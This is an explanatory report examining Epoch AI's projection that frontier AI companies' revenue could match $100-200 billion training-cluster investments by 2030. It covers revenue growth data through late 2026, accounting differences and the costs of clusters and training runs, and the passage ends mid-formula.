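# Epoch AI's projection that AI revenue could match $100 billion training investments by 2030

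## What the report claims and how its argument runs

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts how artificial intelligence will develop by the end of the decade if recent growth rates continue. Most of its roughly one hundred pages cover computing power, data, electricity and what AI might do for science, while the argument about revenue takes up about one page and a chart. Epoch AI argues that the companies building the most capable AI systems could be taking in hundreds of billions of dollars a year before 2030, about as much as the hardware for training the largest models of 2030 would cost.

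Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on AI models, chips and companies. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, describes its mission in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025) as improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI. Epoch AI published the forecast, whose lead author is David Owen, on 16 September 2025, together with a shorter web summary, *What will AI look like in 2030?*. That month it also opened a public database of AI companies' revenue, funding and spending on computing (Epoch AI newsletter, 2025).

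Epoch AI forecasts by extrapolating trends. Its default is to measure how fast something has grown, look into the causes, and assume the same growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason for it to stop. Anyone who expects a break therefore has to argue for it. In defence of the method, Epoch AI cites the computing power used for the largest models, which has grown at least fourfold a year since 2010. Someone who extended that trend in 2020 would have predicted the largest training run of 2024 with reasonable accuracy. This is a good reason to extrapolate computing power but a weaker one to extrapolate revenue, where the threefold growth covers only "the last couple of years".

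### The argument step by step

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Inference is running a trained model to answer users or do tasks. A cluster is a large set of linked AI chips that can work on one training run.

1. Training compute for the largest models keeps growing four- to fivefold a year and reaches about 10^29 FLOP by 2030. That is about 1,000 times what the leading models of 2025 used (five years of fourfold growth give 1,024). The largest cluster of 2020, at about 10^18 operations a second, would have needed more than 3,000 years for such a run.
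2. A cluster for runs of this size has an upfront cost of about $200 billion. Upfront cost means what it costs to buy and install a cluster, which then serves for several years and many uses. The amortised cost of a model is the share of that sum that falls on one training run, according to how long the run occupies the cluster. Epoch AI puts it at billions of dollars.
3. The revenues of frontier AI companies have been growing about threefold a year. If they continue, they pass into the hundreds of billions before 2030 and so reach the size of the investment in step 2. Figures for such young companies are often annualised revenue, or run rate: recent revenue scaled up to a full year, for example one month's sales times twelve. This can differ a good deal from the revenue a company books over a year.
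4. Because revenue grows alongside spending, developers have clear evidence of value at each stage of the build-up.
5. They therefore go on investing, and training compute goes on growing as in step 1.

The party that has to be convinced in step 4 is often not the company earning the revenue, since hyperscalers (the largest cloud computing companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google) build most AI data centres. Epoch AI also appeals to the stock market. It estimates that the chipmaker Nvidia's yearly revenue would have to grow to about $200 billion to justify its share price at its existing profit margins. Its customers' spending on AI services would presumably be larger still. The share price is evidence of what shareholders expected in 2025, but whether they were right is in dispute.

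The five steps form a loop. Investment buys compute, compute makes better models, better models bring in revenue, and revenue encourages investment. Epoch AI is fairly open about this, saying that compute can keep growing as long as investment does, and that the capabilities it predicts from more compute are themselves a reason to expect more investment. The trends support each other while things go well, but they can also fail together. One disappointing generation of models would hurt both revenue and investors' confidence, so the trends are not separate pieces of evidence.

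### Why people who forecast capabilities look at revenue

An earlier Epoch AI study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, estimated that the supply of chips would allow training runs of between 10^29 and 5 × 10^30 FLOP. The 2025 projection is at the bottom of that range. *AI in 2030* reexamines the physical limits of data, electrical power, chip production and latency (delays in communication) and finds that none is clearly an obstacle. Epoch AI calls investment "a key uncertainty" and, in the opening of the chapter on compute, the largest one. If AI capabilities follow compute, as Epoch AI holds, then a forecast of capabilities depends on whether someone is willing to spend a great deal of money. Revenue is one of the few early signs of that willingness that outsiders can follow.

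80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, argues in *Will we have AGI by 2030?* that spending on computing power and research cannot keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. It expects that by then either AI will be able to sustain or speed up its own progress, or progress will slow. On that view, whether revenue keeps growing threefold for a few more years would greatly affect how far AI advances this decade.

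### How much the wording promises

Epoch AI does not put the claim the same way each time, and the differences affect how hard the projection is to meet.

The report's summary gives revenue growth as threefold a year, while the caption of the revenue chart gives it as "around 2-3x". Over five years, doubling multiplies revenue by 32 and tripling by 243. A company that earned $10 billion a year in September 2025 (a round number, for the arithmetic) would reach $200 billion in about 2.7 years, in the middle of 2028, if its revenue tripled each year, and in 4.3 years, in January 2030, if it doubled. The lower rate still comes close to meeting the 2030 date, but one poor year would push the company well past the end of the decade.

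Epoch AI gives the size of the investment as "$100B+" in the web summary, $200 billion (close to 1% of yearly US output) in the introduction to the full report, and "hundreds of billions" in other passages. These figures are compatible, and a factor of two matters less than it might seem, because revenue that triples each year doubles in under eight months. The report's conclusion has a worse slip, putting the cost of the largest models at hundreds of billions of dollars. By Epoch AI's own account, that is the cost of the cluster, and a single model costs billions.

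It is also unclear whose revenue has to reach the mark. Epoch AI refers to "AI developers" and "AI lab revenues" in the plural, but does not say whether each leading company should earn as much as its cluster costs or whether their combined revenue should equal that amount. The second test would be much easier to meet, since several companies would each want a cluster.

Epoch AI writes in the full report that revenues "could match" the investments, and in the web summary that they "would match" them and bring returns that "justify" them. Matching means that the two amounts are the same size, and the comparison is between one year's sales and a purchase that lasts for several years. A company with $200 billion in sales still has to pay for inference, staff and everything else before it has anything left for a cluster. Investors can be justified in funding a company that loses money if the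 later returns look large enough, and Epoch AI thinks AI that raised productivity across the economy would be worth trillions. Epoch AI does not go as far as claiming that revenue would pay for the cluster.

### What could break the trend

In its opening summary, Epoch AI names the causes it considers most credible for a departure from the trend. Society could change course if investor sentiment shifted or AI were tightly regulated. Chips or energy could run short. The way AI is made could also change, especially if AI systems took over a substantial part of AI research, in which case progress might be faster than projected.

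The chapter on investment adds recession, war and a stall in capabilities to the things that could stop scaling. If capabilities stalled, investors would stop expecting much from ever larger training runs, and companies would turn to selling models close to the existing level, with lower-cost inference. Revenue might hold up quite well or even grow, but scaling would still stop. Epoch AI does not apply this to its own revenue argument, but it implies that growing revenue is not enough for step 5, because investors also have to believe that the next, larger model will earn more than the present one.

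Epoch AI also allows that investment could be higher than expected. In a simplified economic model where a large enough training run can automate all work, the optimal level of investment quickly rises to more than a tenth of world output.

Epoch AI accepts that it is "certainly possible" for scaling to become too expensive, but replies that there is little sign of this so far and that revenues would match the sums needed if they stay on trend. The full report adds that developers' and chipmakers' spending plans were already consistent with continued growth until 2028. These plans cover about three of the five years, so the argument depends more on the revenue trend for the last two. Heavy spending continued a year later, when a November 2026 note among Epoch AI's *Publications* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone.

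### Criticism of the revenue claim and of the capability forecasts

Direct published criticism of the revenue claim is hard to find. In online discussion, readers who objected to the report mostly criticized its forecasts of what AI will be able to do. One complaint is that the report conflates what a system can do with how much of it an economy can absorb, and neglects what economists know about how slowly inventions spread. Epoch AI concedes part of this, since it expects use to lag behind capability in several fields. The complaint also bears indirectly on revenue, because customers pay for what they have managed to put to use.

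The closest challenge to the money argument came from inside Epoch AI, eleven days before the report. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, starts from much the same picture of investors as step 4. Nobody will stake hundreds of billions of dollars on uncertain returns all at once, so investors will increase spending in steps, perhaps tenfold each, and look at the results before taking the next. But larger steps take longer. Renting chips takes almost no time, buying them takes about half a year, and building a data centre takes one to two years. At around $300 billion, the industry needs new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between plan and use. On the existing trend, a company like OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around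 2030, but the delays would push that to around 2035.

Edelman and Ho question whether developers will have the "clear evidence" they are supposed to have at each stage, though they don't dispute the revenue trend. If revenue triples every year and a cluster takes two years to build, the investor must commit when revenue is one ninth of what it will be when the cluster opens. If the cluster takes three years, the fraction is one twenty-seventh. Revenue could therefore match the cost of the cluster in 2030, as projected, and still have looked far too small when the investor had to commit. However, the delays apply to a company's whole stock of compute, and Edelman and Ho expect that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if companies gave training a larger share. They also grant that companies can sometimes build very quickly, as xAI did when it put up its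 Colossus data centre in 122 days.

Another Epoch AI author had been cautious about extrapolating revenue growth. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, which is not a reply to the report, the author writes that extending current revenue growth with no slowdown would predict the full automation of remote work within ten years, but gives that outcome only about a 30% chance. Although this extrapolation is longer and far more demanding than five years of sales, the author was looking at the same kind of trend and thought it would probably slow.

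### The commission from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind commissioned the report. Epoch AI discloses this at the front and adds that the views are the authors' own. In its review of the year, Epoch AI (2026) mentioned the commission again, alongside paid work for OpenAI and xAI. Epoch AI states in *Our funding* that most of its money comes from grants and donations, and that it keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

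Google sells AI and builds clusters, so it stands to gain if investors and governments come to see spending on this scale as normal. It seems fair to suspect that a commission like this influences which questions get asked. The capability chapters deal with scientific research, a declared aim of Google DeepMind, and the report does not discuss the technology's risks. But it would be unfair to conclude that the growth rates are wrong, since anyone can compare them with what companies have reported. The commission does not give them extra authority either, because the disclaimer rules out reading the forecast as Google DeepMind's own view and the revenue argument does not use confidential accounts from Google.

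Epoch AI's record on independence is mostly good. It asks whether it will have full editorial control before taking on a partner, and it published Edelman and Ho's contrary forecast in the same month as the commissioned one. But Sevilla has admitted a mistake over FrontierMath, a mathematics test that OpenAI paid for. Epoch AI disclosed the source of the funding only to contributors who explicitly asked.

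## The threefold growth in revenue: how it was measured and what happened next

In the year after Epoch AI's forecast, the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew much more than threefold. Growth then slowed abruptly in the autumn of 2026. How much the slowdown matters depends on how the threefold rate was derived and how much growth the projection needs.

### From press reports to a growth rate

OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies in 2025, so outsiders had no regular accounts to work from. Epoch AI collected annualised revenue figures from executives' statements, press releases and news reports based on insiders or leaked documents. It rates each figure "Confident" or "Likely" depending on its source, and warns that companies may misstate their performance and that journalists' estimates vary in accuracy. Companies also have a reason to disclose annualised revenue after a good month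 but not after a bad one. That would make the revenue figures too high, but it would distort the growth rate less if companies did it consistently.

The growth rate with the fullest documentation is the one for OpenAI. On a logarithmic scale, constant growth is a straight line. Epoch AI compared a single straight line with a line that bends once, which allows the growth rate to change. The bent line always fits at least as well, because it has two more numbers to adjust: the date of the bend and the second growth rate. To decide whether the better fit justified the extra numbers, Epoch AI used the Bayesian Information Criterion:

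BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood of the observed data under the best-fitting version of the model. The model with the lower score is preferred, so each extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to outweigh a penalty of ln n. The bent line, with its bend at the end of 2023, had the lower score.

OpenAI's revenue grew 13.8x a year from March to December 2023 (90% interval 9.5 to 20.0), then slowed to 3.2x a year until August 2025 (3.0 to 3.4). The end points of the later period give a similar rate, as revenue rose from $2 billion to $13 billion in 19 months, or about 3.3x a year.

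Epoch AI got the intervals by refitting the model to 5,000 random resamples of the data. The narrow range for the later period means that a constant rate describes those 19 months well. It doesn't show whether the rate will last five more years, and Epoch AI said of a later version of the fit that such intervals reflect only statistical noise in the data. OpenAI's earlier 13.8x rate did not last. Extending it from the end of 2023 would have given about $130 billion by August 2025, ten times what OpenAI had.

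### How much growth the projection needs

The extrapolation itself is one line of arithmetic. If revenue starts at R0 and grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it is

R(t) = R0 × g^t

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) gives annualised revenue for August 2025 of $13 billion for OpenAI and $5 billion for Anthropic, so R0 is $18 billion. Reaching $200 billion would take ln(200/18) / ln g years, which is 2.2 years at threefold growth.

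| Growth per year | Passes $100 billion | Passes $200 billion | Revenue in August 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | February 2027 | October 2027 | $4.4 trillion |
| 2x | January 2028 | January 2029 | $576 billion |
| 1.62x | February 2029 | August 2030 | $200 billion |

The projection doesn't depend on the $4.4 trillion figure, which is hard to take seriously as a forecast for two companies. Their combined revenue would reach $200 billion by August 2030 if it grew about 1.6x a year, and $100 billion if it grew 1.4x, both much slower than the threefold growth Epoch AI cites. For each company to reach $200 billion by itself, OpenAI would need to grow 1.7x a year from its 2025 level and Anthropic 2.1x. Showing only that threefold growth is unsustainable therefore doesn't refute most of the projection.

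### Whether growth has to slow

The most obvious objection to the threefold estimate is that 19 months is very little data. Early in 2026, Epoch AI refitted the trends from when each company passed $1 billion, and found growth of 3.4x a year for OpenAI and 10x for Anthropic. It also found weak evidence that Anthropic had slowed to 7x since July 2025. The longer record made threefold growth look less like a result of the dates chosen, but Epoch AI still called extending recent trends "an aggressive way to forecast revenues", because growth this fast often slows as companies get bigger.

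Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for precedents in October 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws*, he found only seven US companies in fifty years that had grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in sales within ten years. Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years, and Google took ten. Moderna and Cheniere Energy also reached $10 billion quickly but have not yet passed $40 billion.

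A tenfold rise in seven years is growth of 1.39x a year. Even the modest 1.6x is therefore faster than any US company had managed from that size, which makes the base rate a more serious objection than it first appears. Including companies outside the US weakens the objection a little. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, took six years to grow its revenue from $1 billion to $100 billion, an average of 2.15x a year. But ByteDance started from a much lower level, and part of that growth presumably came while it was still small.

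In his Epoch AI essay on multi-decade timelines, Ege Erdil uses the dotcom boom as an example. Internet companies' combined revenue doubled every year on average during the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. Growth then slowed tenfold, and revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000 after adjusting for inflation. Erdil expected AI revenue growth to slow too, though less sharply, with the growth rate falling by around 30% each time revenue doubles.

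AI revenue was $18 billion in August 2025, and at threefold annual growth it first doubles in 7.6 months. If the growth rate then falls by 30% with each doubling, as in Erdil's rule, the next two doublings take about 11 and 15 months, and revenue still passes $200 billion in 2029. The internet companies slowed down at $800 billion, four times the amount at issue here. Erdil's argument is strong against its intended target, the prediction that all remote work will be automated within ten years, but it gives little reason to doubt that AI revenue could reach $200 billion by 2030.

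There may also be no steady trend to extend. Sales of a new product often follow an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off once most likely buyers have it. In *An update on AI's most important number*, an Epoch AI newsletter, You and Bye (2026) suggest that AI revenue may be a stack of such curves. OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised it to an annualised $1 billion in 2023, after which growth slowed to threefold. A second spurt began around the end of 2025, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 and coding agents (models that do programming work on their own) became much more useful. On this account, the 3.2x growth occurred between two spurts, and future growth depends on how many more such jumps in usefulness remain.

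You and Bye frame the disagreement in terms of progress and diffusion. If each improvement in the models attracts new buyers, growth can continue for as long as the models improve. But if customers are mostly catching up with a single technology, growth will fade within a few years. They don't settle which is right, but they expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if the models stopped improving tomorrow. They also calculate that threefold growth from the August 2026 level would make the two companies' revenue as large as the world economy in about six years, so growth that fast has to end at some point. That limit falls after 2030, so it doesn't count against the projection.

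### The first year: far above the line

The companies had planned for less. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2x in 2026 and that Anthropic expected 4x or less. An earlier OpenAI forecast had revenue reaching $100 billion only by 2029. A company's own numbers normally deserve more weight than a trend line drawn through press reports, but plans shown to investors can be cautious. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had exceeded every business plan he had seen, though Microsoft is a large investor in OpenAI, so he was not neutral.

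By August 2026 the two companies had a combined run rate of about $105 billion, according to You and Bye. If it had grown threefold a year, it would have been $54 billion. Their combined revenue grew 3.1x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 7.5x in the first months of 2026.

Nearly all of the growth beyond threefold came from Anthropic. In the year to August 2026, OpenAI's revenue grew about threefold, from $13 billion to a little over $40 billion, while Anthropic's grew from $5 billion to $65 billion. Anthropic had ended 2025 at $9 billion, so its own forecast implied at most $36 billion by the end of 2026, but Fortune (2026) put its revenue at $47 billion in May.

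When a company is growing this fast, its run rate exceeds the revenue it books over the year. Anthropic booked nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, about half the run rate it had reached by December. Booked annual revenue would therefore probably match the price of a cluster well after the run rate did.

The two-company total also leaves out Google DeepMind, whose revenue is part of Google's. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research group Exponential View that the whole generative AI industry had annualised revenue of about $175 billion in June 2026. By that much looser measure, AI revenue had almost reached $200 billion four years early.

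### Why OpenAI had two revenue figures

In the autumn of 2026, news outlets reported OpenAI's annualised revenue as $70 billion and, nine days later, as $50 billion. A difference in accounting explains part of the gap. Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud company, which keeps a share of the price. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives the example of a customer who pays $100 this way. Anthropic books the full $100 as revenue and lists the cloud company's share as an expense (gross booking). On certain partner sales, OpenAI books only the part it receives (net booking). If the cloud company keeps, say, $20, Anthropic reports $100 and OpenAI reports $80, though each has $80 left. US accounting rules permit both methods. The choice depends on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

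Sources told Mills that the $70 billion was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two. *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) gives a somewhat different account, in which the figure was one investor's estimate. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said that the run rate grew 70% between the end of June and the end of September. Press reports had put the run rate above $40 billion in mid-August, and adding 70% to that gives about $70 billion. If the investor did this, the estimate was wrong for two reasons. The 70% growth was measured from the end of June, but the $40 billion figure was from halfway through the quarter. The $40 billion also included money from Microsoft's cloud sales that OpenAI had stopped receiving around April.

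The booked figures support $50 billion as the result of OpenAI's own method. If revenue grew 70% to reach $50 billion, it started at about $29 billion at the end of June. A steady climb between those levels would produce just under $10 billion over three months, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported that OpenAI had told investors its revenue for the quarter was $10 billion.

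This also means that the $105 billion for August adds a gross figure to one that was partly out of date. Correcting for this would not bring the total down to the $54 billion that threefold growth implies. Even if OpenAI's figure were only $29 billion, Anthropic's would have to fall from $65 billion to $25 billion, which would require the cloud companies to keep more than 60% of Anthropic's sales.

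### The slowdown in the autumn of 2026

Anthropic published its third-quarter results in November, in a filing for its stock market listing. Revenue was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That was more than the $16.3 billion it made in the first half of the year (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*). But quarterly growth had fallen from about 144% to 47%. Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. Growth would have been about 52% without them, so they explain very little of the fall.

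Growth of 47% a quarter is still more than 4.6x a year, and tripling in a year takes only 32% a quarter. But Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, argued from early reports of the same results that Anthropic barely grew between July and September. A rough check supports this. At its reported July sales rate of $65 billion a year, Anthropic would have booked $16.25 billion in a quarter without further growth, and it booked only slightly more. The July figure came from the press and may have been too high, in which case growth was more even than it looks. If the figure was accurate, most of the quarter's gain over the previous one came from increases that had already happened by the end of July.

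OpenAI's growth slowed a little later. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That was about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). In October, OpenAI had told investors to expect $70 billion or more by the end of the year. The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed the slowdown at least partly on the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI replied that its enterprise run rate had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising business was growing fast.

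Two flat months after a quarter of 70% growth are weak evidence of a lasting halt. The measure is also partly a projection. In *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, Landymore (2026) describes it as revenue from active subscriptions plus a yearly projection of customers' usage, so it can change when the projection does. Still, OpenAI did fall behind the old trend. Growth of 3.2x a year from $13 billion gives $50 billion at the end of September 2026, which matches OpenAI's actual figure, and $61 billion at the end of November. OpenAI's cautious budget for 2026 has so far been a better guide than the 3.4x trend. OpenAI began the year at about $21 billion, so the budget's 2.2x growth gives $46 billion by the end of December, while the trend gives about $71 billion.

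If growth has really slowed, the effect on Epoch AI's projection is smaller than the headlines suggest, because revenue grew so much in early 2026. To get from $105 billion in August 2026 to $200 billion by August 2030, the two companies together need to grow about 17% a year. Mature technology giants have recently grown 20 to 30% a year, according to You and Bye. Taken separately, the companies need faster growth, about 1.3x a year for Anthropic from its third-quarter sales and nearly 1.5x for OpenAI from November. OpenAI's rate would still be faster than Tesla's and Meta's as they grew from $10 billion to $100 billion.

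## What would cost $100 billion: the cluster and the single training run

Revenue would have to match $200 billion, the price of a whole cluster. A single model costs far less, though Epoch AI's trends give different estimates of how much less.

### Where the $200 billion comes from

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI finds that the price of the hardware in leading clusters has risen 1.9x a year. At that rate, the price rises about 25-fold in five years, so a $200 billion cluster in 2030 would correspond to one costing about $8 billion in 2025.

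That is close to what companies had built by then. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 systems and fitted growth rates to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten most powerful when they started up. The leader in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips and hardware worth an estimated $7 billion. If hardware cost grows 1.9x a year, the leading cluster reaches $100 billion around the middle of 2029 and $200 billion in June 2030. This isn't an independent check on *AI in 2030*, because three of the paper's four authors had posts at Epoch AI and *AI in 2030* cites their work.

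The 90% interval for the trend's growth rate, 1.8x to 2.1x, gives a cost of about $150 billion to $340 billion in June 2030. Pilz and colleagues also think their cost estimate for a single system could be wrong by a factor of three.

The $200 billion also excludes the building. Pilz and colleagues expect a cluster of this size to draw 9 gigawatts, so at $10 billion per gigawatt the data centre would add $90 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a higher estimate, from May 2026, of $38 billion upfront per gigawatt for everything, or about $340 billion for 9 gigawatts, plus $0.9 billion per gigawatt a year to run it. A company that had to buy and house the cluster would therefore need about $300 billion. The extra cost would delay the point at which revenue matches the investment by about five months if revenue triples every year, or by about a year if it grows 1.6x a year.

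### What one training run costs

Suppose the cluster lasts four years and a training run uses all of it for two months, which Epoch AI gives as the recent norm for frontier models. $200 billion spread evenly over 48 months is about $4.2 billion a month, so the run costs about $8.3 billion before power and staff. At the rate above, two months of running costs add roughly $1.4 billion.

The four-year life is only an assumption, but an older method gives a similar answer. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the cost of 41 models that were among the ten largest of their time. In their calculation, hardware loses value as better chips come out, about 28% in the first year. For a short run, their formula comes to

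cost of run ≈ value of hardware at the start × length of run in years × 0.32

A two-month run on a new $200 billion cluster would cost $10.7 billion, and one on a year-old cluster would cost just under $8 billion. Cottier and colleagues also estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million and the training run cost $40 million, including energy. At the same 20-to-1 ratio, a run on the 2030 cluster would cost $10 billion.

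Two months may be too short, however, for the 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI projects. Pilz and colleagues expect the 2030 cluster to perform 2 × 10^22 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and they assume that training runs achieve 40% of the theoretical speed. At that rate, a 60-day run would perform about 4 × 10^28 FLOP. Reaching 10^29 would take nearly five months and cost about $20 billion. Using less precise 8-bit numbers can roughly double the speed, which would cut the run to about ten weeks and $10 billion. Either way, the run would need the whole cluster, whereas between 2019 and 2025 the largest company-owned clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest runs required.

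### The faster trend in training costs

Another trend in *AI in 2030* leads to a higher figure. The amortised cost of training a frontier model has grown 2.5x a year and was reaching hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. At that rate, costs would grow 98-fold in five years, so the successor to a $300 million model from 2025 would cost $29 billion in 2030. Cottier and colleagues found a similar rate, 2.4x a year since 2016, and projected a $1 billion run by the start of 2027. At their rate, the cost would reach about $14 billion three years later. Yet Epoch AI puts the cost of a 2030 model at "billions of dollars".

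The gap arises because training costs grew 2.5x a year while cluster prices grew 1.9x. Over five years, the faster rate produces nearly four times as much growth. Pilz and colleagues say training costs rose faster because companies spent more on research staff and because training runs became 1.4x longer each year, so each run used up more of a cluster's life.

Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. By 2030 they would last 16 months, and a competitor who started later with better chips and methods could overtake the model before it was finished. Epoch AI expects run lengths to level off. If they do, the cost of a run should rise at about the same rate as the price of a cluster, and "billions" is the better forecast for the cost of a run.

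But longer runs also contributed to the four- to fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Pilz and colleagues warn that if runs stopped getting longer, clusters would have to grow faster to keep up that pace. Epoch AI can assume constant run length and keep both cluster prices and compute on trend only if the largest run takes up the spare capacity that leading clusters used to have. By 2030 little or none of that capacity would be left, and any further growth would need more expensive clusters or several clusters working together. A fair range for the cost of one run in 2030 is therefore about $8 billion to $30 billion, well short of $100 billion.

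### What else the cluster does

A two-month training run on a cluster that lasts four years leaves 46 months for other work. Companies need chips to run inference and experiments, generate synthetic data (training material that AI models produce) and train models they never release.

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its computing budget in 2024, using figures OpenAI had shown to investors. About $5 billion went to research and development and $1.8 billion to inference. The final training runs, which produced the released models, cost only about $500 million. Most of that was for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that model's cost from the likely size of its cluster (40,000 to 100,000 chips), the length of the run (90 to 165 days) and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For example, 70,000 chips for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $400 million.

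One company in one year might be unusual, but figures are also available for three others. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those accounts with the estimated cost of the companies' released models. Epoch AI also compiled figures for Anthropic from press reports.

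| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | Final runs as share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | unknown |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 12.3% |

The shares for MiniMax and Z.ai cover slightly different periods from the dollar amounts and have wide error margins. They are also shares of spending, and because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computing operations. Still, in all three cases, the final runs that produce the models customers see account for less than a quarter of spending on research computing.

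Epoch AI argues in *AI in 2030* that inference won't crowd out training as revenue grows, even though every new customer needs computing power, because a company can trade one for the other. A better-trained model needs less computation per answer, and a tenfold increase in training cuts inference roughly tenfold. A company that uses 1 unit of computing power for training and 100 for inference could get results of the same quality from 10 units of each, for a total of 20 instead of 101. Under this rule, an equal split minimizes the total, so training and inference should grow together.

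Anthropic's accounts support Epoch AI so far. Inference took about 40% of Anthropic's computing budget in 2025. That share was less than a third in the first half of 2026, when sales were rising fastest (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

The world's supply of chips is a harder limit. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of all installed AI computing power while it is running, and that the installed total grows 2.3x a year. If runs stay the same length and training compute grows fourfold a year, the largest run would need 40% of the world's AI computing power in 2030. At fivefold growth, it would need 121%. Epoch AI has since written that the overall build-out would have to accelerate for scaling to continue. It thinks this would require "dramatic economic changes", since capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion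 a year.

### Whether more money still buys larger runs

Epoch AI's projection assumes that companies will want a run big enough to fill such a cluster. Doubts about this arose within days of the report. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found better methods of post-training, in which a model that has already learned to predict text practises tasks such as coding. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, $2 million of the new post-training made $20 million of pretraining (the text-prediction stage) as useful as $200 million had been.

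GPT-5 fit a pattern in which the largest models were often not the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected the pattern to end because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large part of the budget. It predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-4.5. Outsiders can't easily check this, since most AI companies keep their training compute secret.

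In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Epoch AI's trend would put the largest runs of 2026 at 4 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gains to better algorithms. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post by 机器之心, reports that he also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run.

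Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models shows why a model's size has become a poor guide to its capability. After pretraining, GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text than o3. But o3 had much more post-training, and it scored 149 on Anthropic's combined index of capabilities, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5.

Anthropic may not be typical. IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he has no access to their data. Anthropic's statement that most Claude models this year used less than 10^26 FLOP also leaves out the largest ones. In a comment on backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov guessed that the biggest Claude models had used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the next one might use 1.5 × 10^27. Those numbers would be only slightly below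 Epoch AI's trend, but they are one person's inferences from prices and chip counts.

Anthropic hasn't been saving money in the meantime. Its spending on computing has grown about 4x a year, as You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, calculated. Denain and Wu's formula shows how little of that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's operations per second × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

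They assume that pretraining uses H100-generation chips, which can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, reach 15% to 35% of that speed in practice, and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. The run then costs between $120 million and $560 million, or about 1% to 6% of the nearly $10 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Post-training uses chips less efficiently and would raise the cost, but several such runs in a quarter would still leave most of the money for other work.

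Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains where the rest might go. He uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

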